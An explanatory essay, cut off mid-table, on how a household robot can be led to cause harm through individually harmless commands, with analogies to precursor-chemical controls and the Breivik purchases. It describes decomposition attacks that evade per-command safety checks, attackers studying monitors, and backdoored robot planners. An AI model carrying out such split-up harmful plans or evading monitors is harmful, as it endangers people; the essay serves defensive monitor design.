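# Detecting harmful plans assembled from individually benign robot commands

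## How harmless commands can add up to a harmful plan

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot. It follows commands, which are single instructions from a person or another program. A safety check can refuse a plainly dangerous command, but someone who knows about the check can break a dangerous task into steps that each pass it. Regulators have long faced the same problem with chemicals and export goods that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. One proposed remedy for robots is a monitor, a system separate from the robot's planner that reads the robot's record and can raise an alarm or stop the robot. The monitor would have to detect the harmful combination in time without halting a lot of ordinary housework.

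Isaac Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957) depicts this problem. Its robots obey a First Law that forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The roboticist Jothan Leebig tells a household robot to detach its own arm and hand it to a woman during a quarrel with her husband, and she kills him with it. Leebig also tricks robots into putting poison in the drink of the planet's head of security. None of the robots knows beforehand that it is helping to hurt anyone.

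Baley concludes that people have been quoting the First Law wrongly. His corrected version begins "A robot may do nothing that, to its knowledge, will harm a human being", and adds "knowingly" to the clause about inaction. He explains that a clever criminal could divide a task among several robots so that none of them could recognize where its own part was leading. Every robot in such a scheme obeys the law, but the victim is still poisoned. Making the robots more obedient to the law would not prevent this, because they lack information about the whole plan.

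A killing in 2017 may have worked the same way, with people instead of robots. On 13 February, Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died after an attack with the nerve agent VX in a Kuala Lumpur airport terminal. Prosecutors charged two women, Siti Aisyah of Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong of Vietnam, with smearing it on his face. DW's *Kim Jong Nam killing suspect freed* (2019) reports that both women said they had taken money for what they thought was a reality television prank. Some weapons experts suggested that each woman might have carried a separate component, so that the poison formed only on Kim's skin. This unconfirmed theory would explain why the attack took two people and why both survived.

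No court settled whether the women knew. Partway through the trial, the judge, Azmi Ariffin, did not accept the prank defence and inferred a "well-planned conspiracy" between the women and four North Korean men who had fled (Ng, *Judge Finds Conspiracy to Kill Kim With VX, Women to Testify*, Associated Press, 2018). He found a prima facie case, meaning there was enough evidence that the women had to answer it (Bernama, *Kim Jong-nam murder*, 2018). In March 2019 the prosecutor dropped the murder charge against Aisyah without giving a reason, which fell short of an acquittal (DW, *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial*, 2019). Doan then pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous weapons and was sentenced to three years and four months (DW, *Kim Jong Nam murder trial*, 2019).

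Azmi's reasoning is still useful because much of it came from comparing separate records. The two women had acted at the same moment and in much the same way, then hurried to separate washrooms. Security footage tied them to the four men, who stood by and never touched Kim. Bernama quotes Azmi describing these men as "part of the chain that led to the murder". Prosecutors took six months of hearings, long after the death, to show how these actions were connected, but a robot monitor would have to connect a series of commands before the last step is carried out.

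### A definition, and a cup of coffee

A set of commands forms a harmful combination if carrying out all of them achieves a harmful goal but carrying out any one of them alone does not. In a decomposition attack, someone deliberately splits a harmful goal into commands that each look harmless.

Suppose a person tells a household robot, in three separate commands, to pour bleach into a cup (*q*₁), move the cup to a table (*q*₂), and later serve coffee in it (*q*₃). This example is adapted from *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), where an attacked planner, not a user, inserts the three steps into an otherwise normal plan.

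The phrase "any single one" needs some care, because a robot's actions change the room that the next command applies to. Let *s*₀ be the kitchen in its normal state, and let *E*(*s*; *q*) be the state of the kitchen after the robot has carried out *q* starting from *s*. Treat *h* as the set of states in which someone has come to harm. The definition then has two conditions:

- *E*(*s*₀; *q*₁, … , *q*ₖ) is in *h*;
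- *E*(*s*₀; *q*ᵢ) is not in *h*, for every *i* from 1 to *k*.

Both conditions start from the normal kitchen, where serving coffee in a clean cup harms nobody. After the first two commands, serving the coffee is the act that poisons someone. A check based only on the words "serve the coffee" will pass the command, while one that also uses the contents of the cup could refuse it. A monitor could therefore keep the earlier commands or track what has happened to the objects. A camera alone may not be enough for tracking, since a little bleach at the bottom of a cup looks a lot like water.

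The definition also includes steps that contribute very little. Moving the cup to the table adds nothing to the chemistry, but it takes the cup away from the cleaning supplies and puts it where people expect to find a drinking cup, which makes the coffee command look more natural. An attacker can add as many such steps as they like, and the robot's ordinary work adds many too. Altaweel and colleagues observe that walking and handling steps unrelated to the cup will separate the three that matter, making it hard to see that those three are connected.

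Whether a command looks harmless depends on the check as well as the command. A strict enough filter would stop the example at *q*₁ by refusing to let bleach near a cup. But people do soak stained cups in diluted bleach, and a filter that refused every ingredient of every possible harm would leave the robot unable to clean a kitchen. The alternative is sequence-level monitoring, which evaluates commands and actions together with what came before.

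### Who gives the commands

How hard that is depends a good deal on who is speaking to the robot, and when.

If one person gives all three commands in one sitting, the robot's log records them all in order, and a monitor only has to look back far enough to find them. This is the easiest version of the problem, but a check that evaluates each command separately still fails.

The same person might spread the commands over days, asking for the bleach on Monday evening and the coffee on Thursday morning. By then the software session may well have ended and Monday's record may be gone, but the bleach is still in the cup. A monitor will miss the hazard if its records don't last as long as the hazard does. Storing more would reduce privacy, however, because a log of everything a household robot does also records much of what the household does.

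A longer memory is not enough when the plan is spread across several accounts or robots. One account has a cleaning robot fill the cup, and two hours later another account has a serving robot pour the coffee. Neither log shows anything harmful, so the monitor also has to link them. Linking means deciding that records from different sessions, accounts or robots belong to one history, which is the set of past commands, actions and object states that the monitor treats as connected. Baley's clever criminal works this way, and Solaria's planet-wide communication network lets such a criminal give the orders from anywhere.

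The commands can also come from several unwitting people, while the person who wants the harm never speaks to a robot. This person mentions to one housemate that the cup is stained and could do with bleach, asks another to have the table laid, and suggests to a guest that the robot makes good coffee. Each of the three then gives the robot one command, for an honest reason they would explain if asked. A monitor that searches for bad intent among the people giving commands will find none, and suspending the account that gave the last command would punish the guest. If the two women in Kuala Lumpur were telling the truth, theirs was a case of this kind.

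An accident can involve the same commands as an attack. One person has the robot soak a cup and forgets about it, then someone else orders coffee. The danger is the same, but nobody chose the steps to cause harm. A monitor that tracks what is in the cup would stop both the accident and the attack, without having to infer anyone's intent. An accident calls for a warning and a clean cup, while an attack calls for a different response. Unlike forgetful people, attackers also study the monitor and change their behavior to evade it, so a monitor that performs well on accidents may do much worse against attacks.

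A check on single commands is the right tool for openly harmful requests such as "Put bleach in my brother's coffee", which states the harm in one line. People try to get such requests past a check by jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt so that the model ignores its safety rules. Others attack the planner itself. Altaweel and colleagues describe backdoors, hidden triggers that make a planner produce harmful actions in response to an innocuous cue, and note that a planner can also produce unsafe actions through reasoning errors. In all these cases, the problem lies in a single request or inside the robot's own system. A decomposition attack can work without any such fault, because the robot understands each command correctly and does what the user asked.

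### From a command to a moving arm

Between the words and the movement there are several layers of software, and the harmful combination is visible in only some of them.

The top level is the command, given in ordinary language, such as "put some bleach in that cup". A planner turns it into a plan, the ordered actions the robot takes to carry out one or more commands. Older planners search through formal descriptions of what each action does. Many newer ones use a large language model, which draws on general knowledge about kitchens and doesn't need a hand-written description of the particular kitchen. Both kinds can output a short list of symbolic steps, such as walk to the kitchen, find the bleach, grab it, pour some into the cup, and put the bleach back.

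Each step on the list starts a skill, a routine for one kind of movement. The skill for grabbing takes the camera image, works out where the bottle is, and computes a path for the arm and a position for the fingers. A lower-level controller converts the path into motor signals many times a second and corrects them using the joints' measured positions. Some recent systems merge the planner and the skills into one neural network that turns images and words directly into movement, so there may be no written plan to inspect.

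Robots also have lower-level safety checks, such as speed and force limits and collision-avoidance routines, which are good at keeping an arm from hitting somebody. These checks can't detect bleach being poured into the cup, because pouring bleach takes the same motion and force as pouring water. The harmful combination is visible only where objects are named and past actions are recorded, which means in the commands, the plan, and any record the system keeps of the room's state. A monitor that checks only commands can miss a harm introduced by the planner, and one that checks each plan separately can miss a harm spread across several plans.

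In 2026, Altaweel and colleagues had a real robot, a commercial arm with a gripper on a mobile base, carry out a harmful household plan that ended with a container of medicine in the trash bin. A tidying robot routinely makes each movement in a plan like that.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Judging a monitor requires four numbers. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the monitor catches. Precision is the share of its alarms that correspond to harmful plans. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless histories that set off an alarm, and the base rate is the share of all monitored histories that contain a harmful plan.

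In an invented example, a monitor checks 100 histories, 20 of which contain a harmful plan. It raises 19 alarms, of which 15 are right and 4 are wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20 harmful out of 100 histories | 20% |
| Recall | 15 caught out of 20 harmful | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 4 alarms among 80 harmless histories | 5% |
| Precision | 15 correct out of 19 alarms | 79% |

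Recall is the share of harmful histories that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Precision, the share of flagged histories that are harmful, also depends on the base rate, so it drops when harmful plans are rarer than in this example, as they surely are in real kitchens. Altaweel and colleagues rank recall first for robots because a missed plan can injure someone, but they consider precision crucial to keeping the robot usable.

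All of these figures can change with the same monitor, depending on what counts as a catch and where one history ends and the next begins. An alarm that sounds after the guest has drunk the coffee identifies the plan correctly but prevents nothing, so a recall figure means little without a deadline. If Monday's bleach and Thursday's coffee are in separate histories, an evaluator who labels each history by itself will mark both as harmless, so the monitor can miss the poisoning and still score perfect recall.

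## How drug precursor control lists ingredients and tracks quantities

Drug regulators have also kept records for decades to detect harm from things that are harmless individually. A precursor is a chemical with lawful uses that can also be used to make drugs or explosives. Pseudoephedrine clears blocked noses, but it is also a starting material for methamphetamine. Potassium permanganate is used to treat drinking water and to process cocaine. Banning such chemicals would hurt patients and water companies, so governments list them and track who ships how much to whom.

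The main international rules are in Article 12 of the 1988 United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances, which 191 states have joined. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a body in Vienna with 13 independent members, monitors how governments apply these rules and runs the databases they share.

### What Article 12 requires

The convention has two lists. Table I has the tighter controls, and Table II is mostly common solvents and acids. INCB recommends chemicals to add, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of member states, votes on them. A decision takes effect 180 days after the Secretary-General tells governments about it.

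Article 12 (UNODC, 1988) deals first with trade inside a country, where governments choose their own measures. They may license the companies that make and sell a listed chemical and stop a company from building up more stock than its normal business needs.

The rules for international trade are firmer. Shipping papers must give the chemical's name, the quantity, and the names and addresses of the exporter and importer, and governments must make sure these papers are kept for at least two years. Companies must report suspicious orders. Governments must provide for seizing a chemical if there is enough evidence that someone intends to make drugs with it. For Table I chemicals only, an exporting country must also warn the importing country before the goods leave, if the importing country has asked for this. Every government must report to INCB each year on what it has seized, important unlisted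 chemicals found in drug making, and the methods traffickers use.

Officials track each chemical separately, and none of these duties involves looking for combinations. The people who decided to list a chemical had already considered what it could be used to make. The article also exempts medicines. INCB therefore treats cold tablets containing pseudoephedrine as outside international control, although it urges governments to control them like the pure chemical.

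### Notice before export

When a company wants to sell a Table I chemical to a buyer abroad, its government enters the seller, the buyer, the chemical, the quantity, the expected point of entry and the dispatch date in PEN Online, a notification system that INCB launched in 2006. Officials in the importing country can then check whether they know the buyer and whether the import permit is genuine. If something looks wrong, they object, and the exporting country can hold the goods while both sides investigate.

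According to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025), 65 exporting countries and territories sent about 34,400 notices of planned shipments in the year to 1 November 2024. Importing countries objected to 8% of them, or roughly 2,750, up from 5% the year before. Most of these objections were administrative, and most of the affected shipments later went ahead, so the objection rate is a poor measure of attempts to divert chemicals from lawful trade into drug making. Mishra's *UN drug alert stops shipment* reports a similar volume for 2025, when more than 190 countries and territories cooperated through the platform and monitored over 34,000 planned shipments.

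The lawful trade is enormous compared with what police and customs seize. INCB's figures for three well-known precursors show the difference in scale:

| Chemical | Notices, Nov 2023–Nov 2024 | Planned trade in that period | Seizures in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine (methamphetamine) | 5,506 | about 1,800 tons | over 15 tons |
| Potassium permanganate (cocaine) | 1,880 | over 33,000 tons | over 148 tons |
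| Acetic anhydride (heroin) | 2,239 | about 0.8 billion litres | 23,695 litres |

Seizures are less than 1% of planned trade in each row, and much of what the authorities seized was never part of that trade. Two tons of ephedrine found in Rotterdam in 2023 had been extracted from plants, which INCB takes as evidence of illicit production in Afghanistan. Most known diversions of acetic anhydride in recent years began in domestic trade, which export notices don't cover.

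The totals are a little uncertain. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), a set of slides for the chemical industry, reports nearly 28,000 monitored shipments for 2024, weighing 32,000 tons in total. That is less than the table's figure for potassium permanganate alone, probably because the two counts use different definitions. The slides also report that importing authorities have viewed 85% of notices since 2006. The other 15% gave no protection because those authorities never viewed them.

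### One shipment stopped, another lost

In March 2025 authorities used PEN Online to stop the diversion of three tons of a precursor of the synthetic opioid fentanyl. The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) estimates that the chemical could have made 1.4 to 3.3 tons of the drug. Mishra converts this into 700 million to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses of about two milligrams each. These figures don't measure how much less fentanyl reached users, since the buyers may have found another supplier.

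The case depended on a recent change to the list. In 2023, when the same chemical was still outside international control, the United States seized 2.5 tons of it on its way to Mexico. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted on 19 March 2024 to add it to Table I, effective 3 December. From then on, an exporting government had to notify any importing government that had asked for notice, and three months later the system helped to stop the shipment. The treaty would not have required notice if the same three tons had left in November 2024.

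Three tons was also a lot for this kind of chemical. Of the five fentanyl precursors already under control, the one with the largest lawful trade had only 900 kg of planned exports in the year to November 2024. Planned exports of another came to two grams, while Mexico and the United States reported seizing over 580 kg of it in 2023. A notice for a large shipment of such a chemical would stand out. INCB suspects that traffickers get it from unregistered dealers, who don't send notices.

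In an earlier case, officials spotted a suspicious shipment, but France released the goods before Libya objected. In January 2024 France gave notice of 500 kg of ephedrine and 500 kg of pseudoephedrine bound for Libya. Both companies appeared to be new to this trade, the amounts were large, and Libya had figured in suspicious shipments before. INCB's staff made enquiries, and the Libyan authorities found that the import permit was forged. They objected in PEN Online within the time France had allowed. But the French authorities had already released the goods after receiving an email, supposedly from an official at Libya's health ministry, confirming that the order was legitimate.

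The chemicals never reached Libya, and there is no record of them leaving the European Union. INCB believes someone diverted them inside the EU. Trade among EU members doesn't count as international trade under these rules, so moving the goods within the common market required no further notice.

### Adding up what a country needs

A single export notice can look reasonable even when the year's total exceeds what the importing country needs. Suppose a country needs ten tons of pseudoephedrine a year, and three exporting countries have each announced shipments of three tons to it. If a fourth announces two tons, the total reaches eleven. No exporter can see the excess from its own records, but someone with all the notices and an estimate of the country's needs can.

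INCB collects such estimates for four precursors of amphetamine-type drugs, including ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. The Commission asked for them in a later resolution, and they aren't part of Article 12. By November 2024, 185 governments had supplied at least one estimate. In several countries, planned imports had exceeded or nearly reached the estimate, and INCB asked those governments to explain.

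The check works only if the estimate is accurate. More than 45 countries and territories were using some figures over ten years old, and others had stated needs far above what they imported. A trafficker's orders can also distort the estimate, as may have happened in Romania. Its stated need for raw ephedrine rose from one ton in 2021 to over eight tons in 2022. In 2023, police from four countries broke up a group that had made at least 4.7 tons of methamphetamine, using tablets from a Romanian company that had designed them for easy extraction. Romania then cut its stated need to zero. INCB thinks the company's demand may have caused the rise. If so, its orders would have looked normal because the estimate already included them.

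Splitting a quantity over time can also hide it. Indian investigators following up a case involving 50 kg of pseudoephedrine bound for Australia and New Zealand uncovered 45 shipments from the previous three years. These totaled about 3,500 kg, an average of less than 80 kg each.

### Unlisted chemicals and shared incident reports

INCB keeps a special surveillance list of chemicals outside the two tables. It contains substitutes and close relatives of listed precursors that illicit drug makers are known to use, and it marks those with no recognized lawful purpose. INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted* states that only governments can access the list, but national authorities can warn the relevant companies about the chemicals on it. Keeping the list confidential makes it harder for traffickers to learn which substitutes officials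 are watching.

Governments can also announce exports of unlisted chemicals through PEN Online Light, a voluntary version of the notification system. Between October 2022 and November 2024, 15 exporting governments sent almost 1,700 notices through it, and importing governments objected to about 13% of them. The main system handles about 20 times as many notices in a single year.

Much of the information about new chemicals comes from the Precursors Incident Communication System (PICS). When customs officers find a suspicious drum or police enter a laboratory, their agency can post the details for colleagues abroad, including pictures, labels and routes. An investigator elsewhere may recognize a company name or a smuggling method and connect two cases that looked separate. Over 700 people in 130 countries and territories were using PICS in November 2024.

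In the preceding year they posted over 500 incidents, involving 147 different chemicals. Only 18 of these, or about 12%, were under international control. Another 38 were on the surveillance list, 76 were in neither group, and 14 were materials for diluting drugs or pressing them into tablets. These add up to 146, so one chemical is missing from INCB's breakdown. The 12% is a share of the kinds of chemical, not of their weight, though INCB adds that most incidents also involved substances outside international control.

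The data in PICS also depend on who chooses to report. In the first ten months of 2024, users reported one seizure of a fentanyl precursor, in the Netherlands, although the news media widely covered such smuggling in North America. One US agency reported 109 of the 130 incidents involving equipment, so a rise in the numbers could reflect either more reporting or more trafficking.

### Designer precursors

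Anyone who reads the two tables can look for a chemical that isn't on them. A designer precursor is a close chemical relative of a controlled precursor, made specifically to avoid the controls. Drug makers convert it back into the controlled chemical or use it as a replacement. It usually has no lawful use apart from research.

A single listing can quickly become outdated, as happened with precursors of MDMA (ecstasy). Two related precursors came under international control in November 2019, and traffickers switched to a similar chemical that was not yet controlled. In 2023 five countries seized more than 42 tons of this substitute, while seizures of the two controlled chemicals totalled less than 2.5 tons. Together, the seized chemicals would have been enough to make over 20 tons of MDMA. The substitute came under international control in December 2024, five years after the chemicals it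 had replaced.

Amphetamine precursors followed the same pattern. Starting in 2014, the Commission gradually listed three substitutes, and traffickers largely replaced them with another group of related chemicals. Eight countries reported seizing nearly 56 tons of that newer group in 2023, enough to make about 15 tons of amphetamine or methamphetamine.

INCB concludes that designer precursors become less attractive to traffickers once they are listed. Seizure figures support this, but they also suggest that much of the trade moves to another chemical. The control tables have grown quickly in response. INCB's timeline shows 28 additions from 2014 to 2024, more than half of the 51 chemicals now controlled.

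In one respect these chemicals are easier to regulate than pseudoephedrine, because they have so few lawful buyers that a ban would inconvenience only a few research laboratories. Ordinary acids and solvents, by contrast, have such large lawful markets that INCB considers close tracking unworkable for most of them and asks governments to concentrate on suspicious orders.

### Listing whole families

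Governments can control a whole chemical family instead of listing each related compound separately. Canada's rule for one fentanyl precursor covers its salts, derivatives and analogues, so a small change to the molecule no longer takes it outside the law. China's rules for three precursor acids cover all their esters, a large class of compounds derived from acids, while the UN tables name only some of those esters.

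The Commission on Narcotic Drugs took a step in this direction in 2024, when it added 16 related designer precursors at once, including relatives that traffickers could have turned to next. By November 2024, INCB had not learned of any new replacement, unlike after earlier rounds of control. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the international listing did not take effect until December.

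A rule that covers a family of chemicals is harder to apply at a port than a list of names. Customs officers sort goods by numerical codes, and most of the newly listed chemicals share a code with other goods unless a country creates a temporary one. The next edition of the international code system, due in 2028, may give them their own codes. Officers also need a laboratory and a chemist to determine whether an unfamiliar powder belongs to a controlled family. A broad definition can include chemicals that pharmaceutical companies need, so lawmakers have to write exceptions.

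Controlling a whole family of drugs can also shift the trade to new routes. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* reports that fentanyl from China made up 97% of the high-purity fentanyl seized from shipments to the United States in 2016 and 2017. China put fentanyl-type drugs under control as a class in 2019, which substantially changed how they were trafficked. Later changes are hard to see in total volumes. *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), from NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, finds that the overall volume of precursor shipments has stayed broadly stable since 2020, while the routes, companies and types of chemical have changed.

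The EU sorts listed drug precursors into four categories. Companies have no binding duties for chemicals outside these categories, though national authorities can act against suspicious transactions. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), numbered COM(2025) 747, would merge the two existing regulations and add a category for designer precursors, with a faster way to list new ones. It would also move much of the paperwork to a central electronic system. The EU had about 4,000 active licences or registrations for trading in precursors in 2023, and the Commission expects the simpler procedures to save more than the new checks cost.

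The Commission adopted the proposal on 3 December 2025, and the Council of the EU circulated it to national delegations on 18 December. It becomes law only if both the European Parliament and the Council approve it.

### A supply shock in 1995

Precursor controls are meant to make drugs scarcer, and a US operation provided an unusually clear test. In May 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. In *The War on Drugs* (2009), Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia compared the months before and after the shutdown, using prices and purity from the agency's records, along with hospital admissions, drug treatment and arrests in California.

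The effect was large. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half and treatment admissions by 35%. Methamphetamine use among arrestees fell by 55%. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within eighteen. A single event like this has no perfect comparison group, but coincidence is unlikely because so many separate measures changed suddenly. The study supports the conclusion that cutting off a precursor can reduce drug use and its harm to health, but that a market can recover from even a very large cut within a year and a half.

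### Limits on cold medicine

The two companies in 1995 were large suppliers that officials could identify and close. By contrast, thousands of pharmacies sell cold tablets, and each box contains only a small amount of pseudoephedrine. The US Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 therefore limits each buyer to 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Shops keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check identification, and record each sale in a logbook.

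Monthly limits on buying cold medicine have to be high enough for patients who need it. An adult taking the maximum dose every day for a month would use about 6 grams, so a limit much below that would start to affect patients. An ordinary buyer can therefore make the same purchase as someone collecting tablets for an illegal drug maker.

Paper logbooks often tracked a buyer's purchases at only one shop. A person could buy 3.6 grams at each of three pharmacies on the same day, for a total of 10.8 grams, three times the legal amount, while every logbook showed a lawful sale. Many states responded with electronic tracking. The pharmacist enters the buyer's identification, and the system adds up recent purchases at every participating shop and can block a sale that would exceed the limit.

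Drug makers got around this by recruiting more buyers, a practice known as smurfing. Ten people who each buy 9 grams in a month collect 90 grams without any of them going over the limit. The system adds up purchases by person, so it doesn't detect that the tablets are being pooled. To find the group, an investigator has to notice something that connects the buyers, such as a shared address or repeated visits to the same shops within minutes of each other. False identification creates a similar problem because one buyer can appear as several.

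*Drug Control* (US Government Accountability Office, 2013) found that electronic tracking helped to enforce the sales limits and gave police useful leads, but had not reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories that police discovered. Smurfing was a major reason. Nationally, discoveries fell after the sales restrictions came in, then rose again as methamphetamine makers changed how they obtained pseudoephedrine and made the drug. Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription, and discoveries there declined. Under that approach, a doctor has to approve the purchase, but people who need the tablets for legitimate reasons also have to make an appointment.

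In April 2024, by contrast, New Zealand ended its prescription requirement for cold and flu medicines containing pseudoephedrine, INCB reports. People can now buy them after talking to a pharmacist, who must record their name and address.

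## How explosives precursor rules look for unusual combinations

The limits on cold medicine apply to one ingredient and are counted separately for each buyer. Rules on explosives precursors also require sellers to notice what a customer buys together. Many of the chemicals used in homemade bombs are also in everyday products such as shampoo, printer ink and carpet cleaner, and a bomb maker generally needs more than one of them.

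The main European law on explosives precursors is *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which replaced a weaker 2013 regulation and has applied since February 2021. Most of its duties fall on sellers, who check who may buy, keep the records and report worrying customers. The authorities normally learn of a sale only if a seller reports it or an official asks for the records.

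### Restricted and reportable chemicals

Annex I of the regulation lists chemicals that members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use above a set concentration, though professionals may. Annex II lists chemicals that anyone can buy. Sellers must report suspicious purchases of chemicals in either annex, even in weak solutions. The only exception is for mixtures of more than five ingredients that contain less than 1% of each listed chemical.

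A concentration limit can deprive a bomb maker of the most useful version of a chemical while leaving ordinary customers with one that still meets their needs. Under the 2013 regulation, the limit for hydrogen peroxide was 12%. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), which includes an evaluation of that regulation, reports that hunters in one country had been bleaching their trophies with a 30% solution and switched to a weaker one after the ban. Another government refused 99% of licence applications for stronger hydrogen peroxide because weaker solutions would be enough. But the evaluation also describes an attack in which all the chemicals were below the limits.

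A country can still license members of the public to buy some restricted chemicals. Officials consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker or different product would work, how the applicant will store it, and any criminal convictions in the EU. A licence lasts three years at most. At each sale, the seller checks the licence against proof of identity and writes on it how much the customer bought.

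According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020), recording purchases on the buyer's licence lets sellers spot a customer who is exceeding the permitted amount or buying a suspicious combination. Unlike a pharmacy's paper logbook, the buyer carries this record, so it links purchases from different shops without a central database. But few people have a licence, as EU countries had granted fewer than 500 in total by the time of the 2018 evaluation. Most have now banned public access, as the country list in the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) shows.

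Business customers don't need a licence, but the seller asks for proof of identity, the company's name, address and registration number, its line of business, and what it will do with the chemical. The seller then judges whether that use fits the business. A check lasts for a year unless a new order differs significantly from earlier ones, for example because it is much larger without a logical explanation or goes to a new address. Because new orders are compared with the customer's own past orders, a patient attacker could place some ordinary-looking orders first.

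Sellers must keep these details for 18 months after each sale, but only for restricted chemicals. If someone pays cash for a reportable fertiliser, the regulation doesn't require the shop to record who bought it. A later search for combinations may therefore find only part of what a person bought.

### What makes a purchase suspicious

A transaction is suspicious if there are reasonable grounds for suspecting that someone intends to make an explosive with the chemical. Article 9 of the regulation tells sellers and online marketplaces to consider all the circumstances, and in particular whether the customer:

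- seems unclear about what the chemical is for;
- seems unfamiliar with that use or can't explain it plausibly;
- wants "quantities, combinations or concentrations uncommon for legitimate use";
- won't prove their identity, address or professional status;
- insists on paying in an unusual way, such as with a large amount of cash.

Most of these signs appear in conversation at a counter. An online seller learns much less about the customer and has to rely more on the goods ordered. A robot's command log is more like an online order.

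Under the regulation, a seller has to compare the purchase with what a gardener, a hairdresser or a cleaning firm would normally buy, rather than check it against a table of forbidden combinations. The rule can therefore cover combinations that lawmakers didn't think of, but it depends on shop staff knowing a lot about other people's trades. The 2018 evaluation cites market research in one country which found that many retailers didn't even know they sold explosives precursors.

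Once a seller considers a transaction or attempted purchase suspicious, they have 24 hours to report it to a national contact point, which must be available day and night. The report should give the reasons for suspicion and, if possible, the customer's identity. Sellers may refuse the sale, but the guidelines advise against refusing if that would put staff in danger. In that case the police learn about the purchase after the chemicals have left the shop.

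The guidelines add further signs, such as a customer who turns down a weaker product that would be strong enough. A single sign should make the seller more attentive but doesn't always require a report. The public version leaves out the rest of the list, which is available only to the Standing Committee on Precursors, an expert group of national authorities and industry associations. As with INCB's confidential surveillance list, secrecy makes the signs harder to evade, but a small shop using the public version has only the more general signs.

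### Searching for combinations in past sales

A shop assistant usually sees one purchase at a time. The guidelines therefore suggest that sellers and marketplaces use software to search their sales for the names of listed chemicals, and then for purchases of chemicals that together can make a known type of explosive. The software could also match customer details to find small purchases by the same person that look suspicious only when added up. These methods are optional, but the law does require "appropriate, reasonable and proportionate" procedures, which can be simpler for a village hardware shop than for a large website.

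The guidelines also recommend reviewing past sales regularly, for instance weekly or monthly. The review covers how many listed products the business sold, in what quantities and where. The seller should report any anomaly to the authorities.

How often a seller reviews sales affects whether a warning can arrive in time. The 24 hours for reporting start when the seller becomes suspicious, not when the customer pays. If a customer completes a combination the day after a monthly review, the seller may not notice it for another month. The 2018 evaluation found that preparing an attack sometimes took only two weeks. Weekly reviews reduce the longest delay to about eight days, including the day allowed for reporting.

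Where sellers use algorithms, the European Commission wants trained people to review the results so that errors don't lead to action against innocent customers. It also encourages sellers to discuss search terms with the national authorities and to set up a "feedback loop" on their reports. Without that feedback, a seller doesn't find out which suspicions were justified and can't improve the search.

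Online marketplaces can find unusual combinations more easily than single shops, because a customer may buy from several sellers through one account. But the guidelines state that a marketplace's duties should not amount to a general obligation to monitor its services. It must have reasonable procedures for detecting suspicious transactions, and it should not be liable for any that those procedures miss.

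The regulation doesn't require unconnected shops to combine their sales records, so a buyer can spread purchases across them, as people did with cold tablets. The evaluation describes an attack whose perpetrators bought reportable chemicals online from different addresses. A national contact point can compare the reports it receives, but it doesn't automatically receive records of sales that nobody found suspicious.

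### The Breivik purchases

On 22 July 2011, Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people by bombing Oslo's government quarter and then shooting people at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. Norwegian customs had sent his name to the country's security service, PST, seven months earlier.

Accounts of this tip differ. The Taipei Times (2012), reporting on the independent 22 July Commission's findings, wrote that customs had told PST about Breivik's purchase of a bomb-making chemical from Poland. PST's self-evaluation, *Evalueringsrapport* (2012), describes a much vaguer tip.

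The tip came from Global Shield, a project in which customs services from more than 70 countries tracked chemicals that can be made into explosives. In November 2010 a Norwegian other than Breivik imported one of these chemicals from a Polish company. A customs officer, apparently on their own initiative, looked up the company in Norway's register of foreign payments and found 63 payments from 41 people that year. Breivik was one of the 41, and PST puts his purchase at 122 kroner, about 20 dollars. The register didn't show what anyone had bought. The customs directorate, Toll- og avgiftsdirektoratet, also describes a list of transactions between the company and its Norwegian customers.

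Customs emailed the list to PST on 3 December. A PST officer searched the service's intelligence register for the importer and found nothing, but didn't search for the 41 customers. PST had chosen a contact point for customs but hadn't decided who should work on the information, and none of the sections dealing with terrorism, extremism or weapons proliferation wanted the job. On 5 May 2011, PST closed the matter without taking action.

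Searching for all 41 names probably wouldn't have led to Breivik either. PST later reconstructed the results and found that 20 of the people had entries in police records on 3 December. Breivik's entries showed a fine for graffiti in 1996, a conviction for riding a moped while drunk in 1997, a dropped financial case and two licensed rifles. Others looked more worrying, including a 15-year-old who had detonated a small explosive charge and a 17-year-old who had reportedly phoned a farm supplier to ask about materials for making explosives. PST estimates that even a well-staffed project would have looked closely at fewer than ten people, and Breivik wouldn't have been among them.

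PST had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it is convincing for December, when Breivik was still living with his mother and hadn't started making the bomb. Over the next five months, more facts accumulated in different places:

| Date | Event | Where there was a record |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Breivik pays 122 kroner to the Polish company | Register of foreign payments, and the list sent to PST |
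| By 22 December 2010 | His firm pays over 15,000 kroner to a company in Poland | Register of foreign payments, without the goods |
| March 2011 | He collects these goods in Sweden | No entry in Norway's customs register |
| By 28 March 2011 | He has a licence for a pistol as well as a rifle | Police weapons register |
| May 2011 | He buys fertiliser | The seller's own records |

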